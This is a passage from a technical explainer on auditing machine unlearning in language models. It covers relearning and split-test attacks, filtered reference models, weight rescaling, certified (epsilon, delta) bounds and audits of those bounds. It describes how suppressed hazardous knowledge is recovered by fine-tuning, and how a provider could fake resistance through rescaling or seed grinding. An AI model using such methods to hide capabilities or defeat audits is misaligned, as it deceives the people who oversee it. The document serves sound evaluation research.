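None of this training contained the forgotten answers, so the jump for gradient difference is strong evidence of suppression. The 400-step JensUn model barely recovered. The two JensUn runs looked almost the same right after unlearning, but the 200-step model recovered much more when the researchers trained it on the retain set. A replay would confirm whether a provider ran 200 steps or 400, but only the relearning test shows how much the difference affects recovery.

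RMU also resisted relearning fairly well in this experiment, although training on general Wikipedia text completely restored the RMU model that McKinney and colleagues tested. The two experiments used different models, forget sets and training data. An auditor therefore can't rely on a published table to judge a method's resistance and has to test the model the provider produced.

Singh and colleagues also ran a version of the split test, training a JensUn model on the forgotten questions from two topics and testing it on the 60 questions from the other three. It answered 3 of the 60 correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. The original model would have answered around 46 correctly if its accuracy on these topics was about the same as on the whole set. When they trained on 2, 5 or 10 of the 20 questions in the Salem topic, the model correctly answered 0 of the other 18, 1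 of 15 and 1 of 10. Storing the weights at lower precision, which has exposed knowledge hidden by other unlearning methods, recovered nothing.

This is much better than gradient difference and RMU did on pretrained facts in Deeb and Roger's experiments, and these facts also came from pretraining. It is meaningful evidence that some runs remove knowledge, or at least make it unrecoverable by ordinary further training. But the samples are small. With 9 correct answers out of 60, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 27%, and with 1 out of 10 it could be over 40%. The number of correct answers also rose between 200 and 1,000 steps. Because the scoring gives the model many chances at each question, a few of the nine may be lucky guesses.

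The strength of the split attack is also unclear. Singh and colleagues ran it only on JensUn, so there is no result for a model known to be hiding the facts. They also report just one learning rate for their main relearning runs, while Deeb and Roger tried six. Repeating the attack on the gradient difference model with a range of settings would show whether it can find hidden answers on these topics.

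### Distilling the unlearned model into a fresh one

A provider could also avoid passing on the old weights by using distillation, which trains a new model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). Here the teacher is the unlearned model, and the student starts from random weights. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so suppressed knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but doesn't affect those outputs can't reach it.

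The student will probably resist relearning better than a model from an ordinary unlearning run. Further training can't restore an old circuit or switch a suppressed layer back on if the student never had either. It would have to teach the fact from scratch.

However, a teacher's outputs can reveal a fact that the teacher never states. In the example of the World Health Organization's founding year, the right answer stood out because its probability was so low, and a student that copies the teacher's probabilities also copies that clue. If the teacher gave both years the same probability, the student would learn nothing from it about which is correct. The method therefore depends on how completely the unlearning run removed the fact from the teacher's outputs, including low-probability ones, on every prompt that the provider uses for distillation.

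Distillation would also free the auditor from relying on the history of a starting checkpoint, because the student's transcript begins with random weights and lists all of its training data. But training a capable student from scratch and replaying that training each take far more computation than 150 steps of unlearning. The student may also lose behaviour that the provider wants to keep, and Casper and colleagues list distillation among the changes that can make a model less safe. The argument for distillation is good, but the auditor should still run the held-out test on the finished student.

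### What a recovery or a failure establishes

If the training part teaches nothing about the test part but accuracy on the test part still rises well above guessing, the weights must have contained the information. For a model with public weights, this result refutes the claim that nobody can extract the knowledge, because anyone could run the same training. It doesn't disprove the influence claim, and neither does a correct answer to a direct question.

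A failed attack establishes much less. In Deeb and Roger's framework, the quality of an unlearning procedure U depends on the best possible attack:

R(U) = max over all attacks A of E[accuracy on V of A_T(U(θ))]

where A_T is an attack that may use the facts in T, U(θ) is the unlearned model, and E is the average over random splits. An auditor can run only some of the attacks. Apart from sampling error, the highest accuracy the auditor finds is a lower limit on R(U), and the true value may be far above it. A failed attack therefore bounds what that attack can recover, with those settings and that data, and says nothing definite about the others.

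RepNoise adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text to make harmful fine-tuning harder. When Deeb and Roger tested it, they tried a wider range of learning rates and training lengths than usual, and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. An auditor who had tried only a few settings might have passed the model.

The split test could miss knowledge hidden in certain ways, however wide the search. Deeb and Roger expect it to fail if each fact is hidden in a separate part of the network, since training on T would then expose only the facts in T. The test also can't show whether a model has lost a skill such as coding, because the auditor can't divide the skill into independent pieces when training on one piece improves the others. Much hazardous capability is partly skill, so a low recovery rate on isolated facts leaves that part untested.

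A failed relearning attack is weaker evidence of removal if the attack often misses hidden knowledge. In the earlier example, a pass on the accuracy test raised the probability of removal from 50% to about 53%. Suppose the auditor then runs a held-out relearning attack that misses 20% of the models with hidden knowledge, whether or not the accuracy test would have caught them. If the attack recovers nothing, the probability of removal rises to about 85%. If the provider has trained the model to resist this kind of attack, and the attack therefore misses 70% of such models, the probability rises to only about 61%.

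These miss rates are invented, and nobody has measured them for a large model in use. The auditor can roughly estimate the real rates by running the same attack on a model known to hide the facts, as Deeb and Roger did. The auditor can also run it on a model that never had the facts, such as one trained on filtered data. Only the difference between that model's recovery and the unlearned model's shows how much knowledge the attack uncovered rather than taught.

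## Comparing with a model that never had the knowledge

Deeb and Roger objected to counting the steps to recovery because the count has no reliable baseline. A model that never had the knowledge can provide one. If an unlearned model regains its accuracy after 300 steps and this reference model needs 3,000, the unlearned model probably recovered faster because some knowledge was left in its weights. If both need 300, the quick recovery is not evidence that any knowledge was left.

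Unlearning researchers have long measured this delay. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) defines relearn time as the number of passes through the forget set that an unlearned model needs to regain the original model's accuracy on it. It also describes the anamnesis index, which divides that time by the time a retrained model needs. An index near 1 suggests effective unlearning, and one far below 1 suggests remaining information. *Fast-NTK* (2023) calls the retrained model the "golden baseline".

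A score above 1 is harder to interpret. A model can't know less about the forget set than one that never had it, so any extra delay must have another cause, such as weights that respond poorly to training. Even so, *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) treats delay as the goal.

Rosati and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to sort news articles by topic, then made it unlearn two of the four topics. The unlearned model needed 252 steps on average to relearn them. A copy of BERT-Tiny without the news training needed only 75, and a model with random weights needed more than 1,000. The score is therefore 3.4 with the pretrained copy as the reference and about 0.25 or less with the random model, so the unlearning looks excellent or poor depending on the reference. The pretrained copy is the better choice, but it isn't a close match,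 since it reached only 34% on the two retained topics, compared with 96% for the unlearned model.

### Building a reference model

A good reference model has the same architecture and amount of training as the original, and the same data except for the knowledge in question. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built models like this for hazardous biology, training several language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on all the data. For the most strictly filtered model, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. They repeated some of the remaining documents so that both models trained on the same number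 of tokens.

The test questions needed filtering too. On WMDP's biology questions, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so a model can do much better than guessing without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The models trained on filtered data scored at chance on that version.

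The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology, for up to 10,000 steps. They ran this attack four times on each model, twice updating all the weights and twice training only a small set of added ones. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by earlier post-training methods. The main comparison was with circuit breaking, which, like RMU, disrupts a model's activations on harmful text.

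The researchers also fine-tuned the models on general Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. This is better evidence of hidden knowledge than a step count, because the filtered models' unchanged scores show that the Wikipedia text doesn't teach the answers. The RMU models that McKinney and colleagues restored with Wikipedia text probably recovered for the same reason as the circuit-breaking models.

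An auditor can rarely afford to train such a reference from scratch, but O'Brien and colleagues released their models and suggest using them to study unlearning. An auditor could run the provider's unlearning procedure on the unfiltered model, attack the result, and compare it with the filtered model under the same attack. Even if a replay confirms that the provider used the same procedure, this comparison is only indirect evidence about the provider's model, because the procedure may work differently there.

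### Filtering compared with unlearning

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared RMU with three kinds of filtering. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Document filtering removes whole documents. Token filtering targets only the medical words and phrases, in one of two ways. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. With token removal, a placeholder replaces them.

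Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. For each model they chose the learning rate that got there in the fewest steps. At 1.8 billion weights, the RMU model needed

- 1.5 times fewer tokens than the model with document filtering
- 3 times fewer than the model with loss masking
- 13 times fewer than the model with token removal.

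The relearning score for the same RMU model is 0.67, 0.33 or 0.08, depending on which filtered model is the reference. Document filtering misses medical passages in documents on other subjects, so a model trained on the remaining documents still learns some medicine. That model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. The model trained with token removal did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. An auditor who uses a loosely filtered reference will therefore underestimate how much knowledge an unlearning run left behind.

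The gap between RMU and filtering grew with model size because RMU's resistance, measured as a share of the original training computation, fell faster than that of any kind of filtering. Before the attack, the RMU model also predicted medical text much worse than the filtered models did, but it improved steeply almost as soon as the attack began. Its performance before the attack poorly predicted how much medical knowledge it could recover.

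In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with suppression during the original training. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens, and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one gradient ascent step on the most medical of the removed documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model then needed to train on to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

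| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

RMU looks better here than in Rathi and Radford's experiment because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model already trained on filtered documents. The RMU column therefore measures the resistance RMU adds to filtering. At the largest size, DETER needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone. DETER's settings changed slightly at that size, and each model was pretrained only once, so exactly how much this advantage grows with scale is uncertain.

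The DETER model relearned medicine much more slowly than the filtered model, even though it had been exposed to more medical text. Both trained on the same filtered documents, and DETER then added gradient ascent on some of the medical documents. Gradient ascent can leave traces of a fact in the weights. The slower relearning can't show whether the models differ in how much medical knowledge remains or only in how they organise it, and Glarou and Jaggi leave that question open.

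A smaller experiment in *DETER* shows that a bad score before the attack doesn't mean the model will resist it either. Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate optimiser averages for ordinary training and for suppression. When they used shared averages in a 113-million-weight model, suppression raised the loss on medical papers by 10.99 instead of 0.47. Yet the two versions needed almost the same amount of fine-tuning to recover, 1.62 and 1.66 times as much as filtering alone. Nearly all of the additional loss disappeared in the first few steps of the attack.

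### How quickly an ignorant model learns

Every model in the table reached the unfiltered model's loss. Even the largest DETER model needed only 2.09 million tokens to do so, 0.01% of its original training data.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar weakness in protein models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to three billion weights. The models became worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins, but fine-tuning on the removed virus families restored the lost performance. Fine-tuning cost more for larger models, but only about $80 of GPU time for the largest. Filtering therefore gave little protection in this case against anyone who had the sequences and a small budget. Developers have sometimes cited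 filtering to justify releasing a model's weights, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

Filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 305 million tokens of training, about 3,000 times as many as the largest filtered model in *DETER* needed to recover. The different tests probably explain much of this gap. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, while WMDP tests specific facts that may appear in only a few of the training documents. The models, data and learning rates also differed. An auditor therefore needs to run the same attack and the same test on both the reference and the unlearned model, because recovery times from different studies aren't comparable.

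### Changing the speed without changing the model's answers

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues showed that the speed of recovery depends partly on how the weights represent a model's computation, even when the computation stays the same. This challenges the idea that filtering makes a model resistant because it removes information.

Their main example uses attention, the part of a language model that decides how much each token should draw on the others. It multiplies the activations x of one token by a matrix of query weights, W_Q, and the activations x′ of another by a matrix of key weights, W_K. The dot product of the two results determines how much attention the first token pays to the second. For any positive number α,

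(αW_Q x) · (α⁻¹W_K x′) = (W_Q x) · (W_K x′)

So anyone can multiply all the query weights by α and divide all the key weights by α without changing any of the model's answers. This takes one pass over those weights and no training. The step is reversible, so the weights still contain the same information.

But training does change. With α = 8, a key weight of 0.8 becomes 0.1. Moving it by 0.01 now has the same effect as moving it by 0.08 did before, so the gradient is eight times as large and the training program takes a step eight times as long. Each unit of that step also has eight times the effect, so the key weights effectively learn 64 times as fast. The query weights learn 64 times as slowly. The net effect on recovery depends on the model and the attack.

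Rosati and colleagues applied this to the unfiltered and most strictly filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They trained each model on 1,173 of WMDP's biology questions and tested it on the other 100. Each attack ran for 293 updates. The figures below come from three runs, each with the questions in a different order.

| Model | α | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions | Final accuracy on training questions | Final accuracy on test questions |
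|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Before rescaling, the filtered model finished about ten points behind the unfiltered one on the training questions. Rescaling closed that gap (69.3% against 68.9%). Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it slower than the original filtered model, even though it had seen the biology that the filter removed.

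The experiment doesn't support Rosati and colleagues' broad conclusion that the tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the weights happened to represent the model. The near-tie is on questions the models had just trained on. On the test questions, rescaling cut the gap from 14.7 points to 6.0, and 100 questions are too few to tell whether the remaining difference is real.

The comparison also favours the filtered model, because Rosati and colleagues did not try α = 8 on the unfiltered one. An attacker who can rescale one model can rescale the other, and the unfiltered model might also have sped up. The two lowest test scores in the table, 45.3% and 42.7%, need not reflect any knowledge of biology, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full WMDP biology set. The random split may also have put near-duplicate questions on both sides.

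The attack was also narrow, using plain gradient descent at one learning rate. Other optimisers respond differently to rescaling, and if an attacker trained only weights outside the query and key matrices, rescaling those matrices would make no difference. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on scientific text rather than test questions, and for up to 10,000 steps. Rosati and colleagues accept elsewhere in their paper that their conclusion concerns these runs and this training budget. As of early December 2026, O'Brien and colleagues seem not to have published a reply.

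The slowed unfiltered model is the more important result for an audit because it shows that a provider could make a model look more resistant to this attack without removing anything from it. If the provider rescaled the weights after the recorded run, an auditor who compared the deployed weights with the replayed ones would notice. If the rescaling was part of the recorded procedure, the weights would match, and the auditor would have to find the rescaling in the transcript.

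An attacker can also use rescaling to speed up recovery. In the BERT-Tiny experiment, Rosati and colleagues rescaled one of the unlearned models with α = 32, which cut its recovery from 280 steps to 25. The pretrained copy needed 75 steps, so rescaling made the unlearned model look less resistant than the copy instead of much more resistant, without changing its answers or the information in its weights.

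### No information, but recovery in one step

Rescaling changes the speed of recovery without changing the information. Rosati and colleagues also prove that a model with no information can still recover quickly. In a one-weight version of their two-parameter example, the output starts at 0 for every input, so it carries no information about the right answer. One training step then makes every answer correct. This is possible because the input already contains what the model needs, and training only has to connect the input to the output.

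The researchers built a larger version on Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights. They froze the model and added a small set of layers for sorting news into four topics, with one layer set to zero so that every article produced the same output. When they trained only that layer, the model typically reached 70% accuracy after a single step. They then shrank the weights of a frozen layer that feeds into the zeroed one. The outputs before training were still identical, but recovery took 51 steps with those weights at 0.05 times their original size and 306 steps at 0.02 times. At 0.015 times, no run recovered within 500 steps.

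This delay gave no real protection, because an attacker could restore the original speed exactly by raising the learning rate. An auditor who tried only one learning rate would have reported strong resistance in a model that could recover in one step.

Conversely, a model can still contain a fact but relearn it no faster than one that never had it. Rosati and colleagues describe a model whose only weight, θ, is also its output. θ starts at 0, and the model trains once on a secret answer, Y, which is either +1 or −1. It then trains on harmless examples whose correct output is 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first step moves θ to ±0.5, and each harmless example halves it. After ten of them, θ is about ±0.0005, but its sign still gives the secret answer with certainty.

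If we train this model on Y again at the same learning rate, its loss, ½(θ − Y)², falls below 0.01 after three steps. A model that starts at θ = 0 and has never seen Y also takes three steps. The relearning score is therefore exactly 1, which people would usually interpret as successful unlearning, although anyone who looks at the weight can read the answer.

### Evidence for absence and evidence for slow recovery

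Whether information is absent from a model and how slowly the model recovers it are separate questions. Someone who wants a phone number removed needs it to be absent from the weights, and a slow relearning attack doesn't show that, because it doesn't rule out other ways of extracting the number. A regulator worried that an open-weight model could help someone grow a pathogen also needs recovery to take a lot of compute, because even a model with no such knowledge may learn it with little compute.

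To look for remaining knowledge, an auditor can run the held-out relearning attack on both the unlearned model and the reference model and compare their scores on the test facts. The number of steps doesn't matter for this comparison, provided both models train until their scores stop rising.

To show that recovery is slow, the auditor has to use the fastest attack they can find. The search should cover a range of optimisers, learning rates and rescalings, and use training data that teaches the missing knowledge directly, as a real attacker would. The auditor should search just as thoroughly for attacks on the reference model, because otherwise the difference may only show which model the attack was tuned for. The auditor should report how many tokens and how much money recovery took, and what accuracy counted as recovery. A regulator cares about these figures for the unlearned model, while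 comparing them with the reference model's shows whether unlearning made the model harder to teach than leaving the data out would have.

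## Adding a proven bound on what the procedure leaves behind

Tests on a finished model cover only the attacks that the auditor tries. For a few unlearning procedures, researchers have proved a bound that covers every attack on the final weights, including attacks nobody has thought of. Such a bound makes a transcript much more useful, because a matching replay shows that the provider ran the procedure that the theorem covers. Together, the theorem and the replay can meet Thudi and colleagues' two requirements, that the procedure ensures removal and that somebody verifies it was run.

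### What epsilon and delta bound

Certified unlearning borrows its definition from differential privacy, a way of training a model so that adding or leaving out any one record hardly changes the distribution of results. Let A be the original training, D the training data, D_f the forget set and U the unlearning procedure. Let Ā be a reference procedure that uses only the retained data, D∖D_f. Then U is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every forget set and every set S of possible final weights,

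P[U(A(D), D, D_f) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[Ā(D∖D_f) ∈ S] + δ

P[Ā(D∖D_f) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[U(A(D), D, D_f) ∈ S] + δ

Here δ is a small probability, often 10⁻⁵, that allows for rare exceptions. It is unrelated to the tolerance δ in a replay. Exact retraining is the case where ε and δ are both zero.

Suppose δ is zero and an observer thinks a model is equally likely to have gone through unlearning or to have never seen the forget set. No matter how the observer examines the weights, the odds in favor of either answer cannot exceed e^ε to 1. With ε = 1, the limit is 2.72 to 1, or a probability of 73%. With ε = 50, it is about 5 × 10²¹ to 1, which allows the observer to be practically certain, so a certificate with that value guarantees almost nothing.

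The same inequality limits attacks. If an attack extracts a phone number from 1% of reference models, it can extract the number from at most 2.72% plus δ of models certified at ε = 1. This includes attacks that use relearning or rescale the weights, because the attacker still starts with final weights drawn from one of the same two distributions.

The bound also limits how much the weights can depend on a fact. Suppose only the forget set gives the World Health Organization's founding year, and compare the unlearned model with the one we would have if the year had been 1949. Each is within a factor of e^ε of the same reference, so they are within a factor of e^(2ε) of each other. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, someone who starts at even odds between the two years could use the weights to reach at most 7.4 to 1 in favour of the right one. Deeb and Roger's definition of removal would require the odds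 to stay even.

### Fine-tuning with clipping and noise

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, prove such a bound for a method that works on any trained model:

1. If the weights, taken as one long vector, are longer than C₀, shrink them to that length.
2. Compute a gradient on retained data only, and shrink it to length C₁ if it is longer.
3. Take a training step with learning rate γ, then add random Gaussian noise with variance σ² to every weight.
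4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been T noisy steps.
5. Fine-tune on the retained data without noise or clipping, to restore accuracy.

The last step can't weaken the guarantee, because it makes no further use of the forget set. In the basic version, the noise has to satisfy

σ² = 9 log(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T)

After the first step, a model that saw the forget set and one that did not are at most 2C₀ apart. Each clipped gradient can push them apart by at most another 2γC₁. The bracketed term is half the largest possible gap, and the noise must be large enough to hide that gap. Halving ε doubles the standard deviation of the noise. The formula applies only when ε is below 3 log(1/δ), about 34.5 for δ = 10⁻⁵, so a provider could not use it to certify ε = 50 at that δ.

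A second version, model clipping, shrinks the whole weight vector after each update instead of shrinking the gradient. Each noisy step then multiplies δ by a factor below 1, and the theorem gives the number of steps needed to reach the target.

Neither version assumes anything about the loss function or the original training, so the bound holds for any starting weights, even when we compare a trained starting model with a random one. At ε = 1, a result that the procedure almost always reaches from the trained model must also occur at least about 37% of the time (1/e) from random weights. The noisy steps must therefore erase nearly everything specific to the original model, including the knowledge that the provider wants to keep.

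The experiments are consistent with this. Koloskova and colleagues removed a random 10% of the training data from image classifiers with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights, at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. In the run they plot, accuracy fell almost to zero during the noisy steps. The larger classifier then needed 23 passes through the data to reach 50% accuracy, compared with 30 for retraining from scratch. They interpret the quick recovery as a sign that useful information survived, but the theorem implies that little could have survived at ε = 1.

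They also tried a larger image model and applied unlearning only to its last few layers. The earlier layers had been trained on public data that didn't include the forget set, so they didn't need to change. On a task with 100 classes, their method took 32 passes to reach 60% accuracy, and retraining the last layers took 34. A provider whose forget set was in the pretraining data has no layers like these that it can leave unchanged.

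### Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint

Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, start from a checkpoint that the provider saved before the end of the original training. Suppose that training took T steps:

1. Load the checkpoint from K steps before the end.
2. Train for K steps on the retained data only.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the final weights, once.

If the provider saved no such checkpoint, it can compute one backwards from the final weights. The early checkpoint has already learned from the forget set, but the theorem limits how far it can be from the checkpoint that training without the forget set would have reached. The standard deviation of the noise is

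σ = 2mG · h(K) · √(2 log(1.25/δ)) / (Lnε)

h(K) = [(1 + ηLn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1] · (1 + ηL)^K

where n is the number of training records, m the number to forget and η the learning rate. G is an upper limit on the length of any record's gradient, and L limits how fast the gradient can change as the weights move. When K = T, h(K) is zero and the method becomes a full retraining without noise.

This theorem has more conditions than the first one. The loss must be smooth, so that L exists, and ε can be at most 1. The original training must also have been plain gradient descent on the whole dataset at every step, whereas in practice providers train on small batches.

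The formula also shows that rewinding helps more when ηL is small. With T = 100 and a forget set of 1% of the data, rewinding half of the training cuts the noise roughly in half if ηL = 0.001, but by only about 5% if ηL = 0.1. At the larger value, even rewinding 90% of the training cuts the noise by just 43%, because small differences between the two runs can grow exponentially and the noise must cover the worst case.

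Mu and Klabjan's experiments depart from the theorem. They trained on large batches instead of the whole dataset, because full-batch training took too much computation, and they estimated L and G from samples. If an estimate is too low, the added noise is too small. Their membership tests are encouraging, but the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the models they tested.

### What the replay has to check

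An auditor can't skip the replay and infer the guarantee from the model's behaviour. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves this for differential privacy, by showing that a trainer can always plant an undetectable backdoor that leaks the training data to chosen people. The auditor has to compare the transcript with the theorem's conditions:

| Item | Noisy fine-tuning | Rewind-to-delete |
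|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Any trained model, shrunk to length C₀ | The genuine checkpoint from K steps before the end |
| Original training | No condition | Full-batch gradient descent for T steps at learning rate η |
| Data | Only retained records, including in the final fine-tuning | Only retained records in all K steps |
| Clipping | Every gradient, to length C₁ | None |
| Noise | On every weight after each of the T noisy steps | On every weight, once at the end |
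| Constants to justify | None beyond the settings | L and G |

The auditor needs the whole chain of proofs for the starting checkpoint with rewind-to-delete, but not with noisy fine-tuning, because the noisy fine-tuning theorem covers any starting weights. Hidden copies of the forget set in the original training therefore don't matter for noisy fine-tuning, as long as the retained data has none.

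Koloskova and colleagues' proof covers only plain gradient steps that keep no memory of earlier ones. If the provider used the Adam optimiser during the noisy steps, the theorem would not apply, because Adam's running averages carry information from one step to the next.

Unlearning can fail because of how the provider chose its settings, even when the transcript looks perfect. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (Suriyakumar and Wilson, 2022) proves that the approximate unlearning algorithms published by then fail if the provider tuned the settings on data that included the forget set. A common way to tune settings is cross-validation, which tries several settings on different splits of the data and keeps the best. If the data includes the forget set, the chosen settings can carry information about the deleted records. A replay would not reveal this, so the auditor needs a separate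 account of the tuning.

### Whether the noise was random

A replay can confirm that the provider added the recorded noise and that its variance is about right. It can't show that the provider drew the noise at random, because any single noise vector is a possible draw. The theorem is about the whole range of results that random noise could produce.

A dishonest provider could run the procedure with 1,000 seeds and submit the model that kept the most of what it was supposed to forget. *VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) calls this grinding seeds. Picking the best of 1,000 runs can make a rare outcome up to 1,000 times as likely, so at ε = 1 the factor of 2.72 in the definition becomes 2,718. Each of those runs would pass a replay. A provider who makes up the noise instead of sampling it can weaken the bound even further.

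Publishing the seed creates a different problem, because anyone who has it can regenerate the noise. With rewind-to-delete, they can subtract the noise from the final weights and get the noiseless model, which the theorem doesn't cover. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2022) points out that keeping the noise secret lets a dishonest publisher of statistics blame it for distorted results, since nobody can inspect the noise without defeating its purpose.

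The second problem is less serious in an unlearning audit because the guarantee never protected the forget set from the auditor, who already has the starting checkpoint containing the knowledge. It protects the forget set from people who see only the final weights, and it still holds against them if the auditor keeps the seed secret. The guarantee does little if the original weights are already public.

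Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential-DPproof*, solve the first problem for private training by having both sides contribute to the seed:

1. The provider picks a random number k and sends the auditor a commitment to it, which fixes k without revealing it.
2. The auditor picks a random number r and sends it to the provider.
3. The provider combines k and r into the seed and derives all the randomness from it.

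Neither side can steer the choice of seed. The provider then proves in zero knowledge that it trained correctly with that seed, so the auditor never learns it. The whole process took about 100 hours for a small image classifier. Abdolmaleki and colleagues prove each training step separately and merge the proofs into one of 3 to 4 KB, which takes 2 to 5 milliseconds to check. The provider's work still grows with the amount of data.

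Trusted hardware is much faster. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) draw the noise inside a protected part of the processor that the provider can't tamper with, compute the gradients on ordinary GPUs, and recompute a random sample of steps. Fine-tuning language models this way took 4.4% to 14.9% longer.

Ge and colleagues accept that, because of the sampling, a trainer might cheat on up to about 50 steps without detection. The attacks they tried gained little accuracy and leaked nothing measurable, but they calculate that the worst possible attack could multiply ε by hundreds. They also found that a trainer can hide small deliberate changes within the tolerance for rounding errors, so their system adds up the discrepancies it detects and stops the run if the total gets too large.

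These systems verify private training and have no unlearning mode. But unlearning by noisy fine-tuning uses almost the same steps as private training, and a run of a hundred steps or so is short enough to replay in full. The auditor therefore needs only the exchange that fixes the seed, not the proofs or the spot checks. That exchange should take place after the provider has committed to its data, settings and starting checkpoint. If the provider abandons a run and asks for a new seed, the auditor will know.

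### Auditing the bounds by experiment

In July 2026, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, tested both certified methods and several uncertified ones. Koloskova is also the first author of the noisy fine-tuning paper. Each run of the audit has four steps:

1. Divide the candidate forget data into batches and put a random half of them into the training set.
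2. Train a model on that set and the retained data, then unlearn the chosen batches.
3. From the unlearned model's confidence on each example, guess which batches it once trained on, with the option to skip doubtful ones.
4. Count the correct guesses and work out the smallest ε that could explain them, at 95% confidence.

If unlearning worked perfectly, the auditor's guesses would be no better than chance. The auditor knows the initial weights and the order of the training data, and learns what to look for from many practice runs. The audit gives a lower bound on ε, so a bound of 80 means that any claim of a smaller ε, with δ = 0, is almost certainly false.

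One dataset was CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes. The researchers chose a forget set of 4,500 images, either at random or from largely separate classes. The other dataset was Shakespeare's plays, where the model had to forget the lines of 33 out of 300 roles. The table gives the lower bounds on ε.

| Method | CIFAR-100, random images | CIFAR-100, separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
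| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data only | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Alternating descent and ascent | about 100 | 0 to 66 | 0.17 to 14.42 |
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |
| Model clipping (certified) | about 0 | about 0 | not tested |
| Rewind-to-delete (certified) | small | small | not tested |

The high numbers after gradient ascent on CIFAR-100 are strong evidence that the model still carried clear traces of which images it had trained on. The Hessian-based method, which estimates the effect of the deleted data from the curvature of the loss, could mislead auditors because it comes with a theorem. According to Sarmasarkar and colleagues, that theorem requires a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which neural networks don't have. A replay of the run would still match, even though the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply.

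The low numbers are much weaker evidence than they appear to be in the table. The auditor made guesses on 4,500 single images for the uncertified methods, but on only six batches of 750 for the certified ones. Sarmasarkar and colleagues calculate that perfect guessing on six batches over ten runs would give a bound of only about 4, and that even the 100 runs they used for model clipping would give a bound below 7. When they audited gradient ascent with nine batches of 500, its bound fell from about 80 to 1.3 or less. The audit therefore could not have given a certified method a score of 80, however badly the method worked.

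The audit results for the certified methods are consistent with the theorems but add little support to them. The bounds for model clipping stayed near zero even at a nominal ε of 100,000, where the theorem guarantees practically nothing, so either the method does far better than its theorem guarantees or the audit is too weak to detect what remains. The rewind-to-delete models had little to forget because their accuracy was only about 4% to begin with, a result of the full-batch training that the theorem requires. The audit also assumes δ = 0, whereas both certified methods allow a small positive δ. The 0.17 for gradient ascent on Shakespeare does not prove removal either.

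An auditor also can't run this test on a single submitted model, because ε describes a procedure and the test needs many rounds of training and unlearning. Each round took up to an hour for these small models. Xu and Strohmer (2025) argue more generally in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* that a guarantee relative to an unknown retrained model is hard to audit. They propose one that an auditor can check with only the released model and the original data.

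### Large models, large forget sets and whole topics

None of these studies certified a language model with billions of weights. Koloskova and colleagues name the number of weights as a main obstacle. Noise with standard deviation σ on each of d weights has a total length of about σ√d, which is about 141σ for 20,000 weights and 84,000σ for seven billion. The noise grows with the number of weights, but the clipping limits stay the same unless the provider raises them, which requires more noise.

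In Sarmasarkar and colleagues' tests of the Hessian-based method, more noise increased forgetting but reduced accuracy. With the original noise, the lower bound was 142.5 and the model classified 51% of test images correctly. With ten times as much noise, the bound fell to 0.20 and accuracy to 19%.

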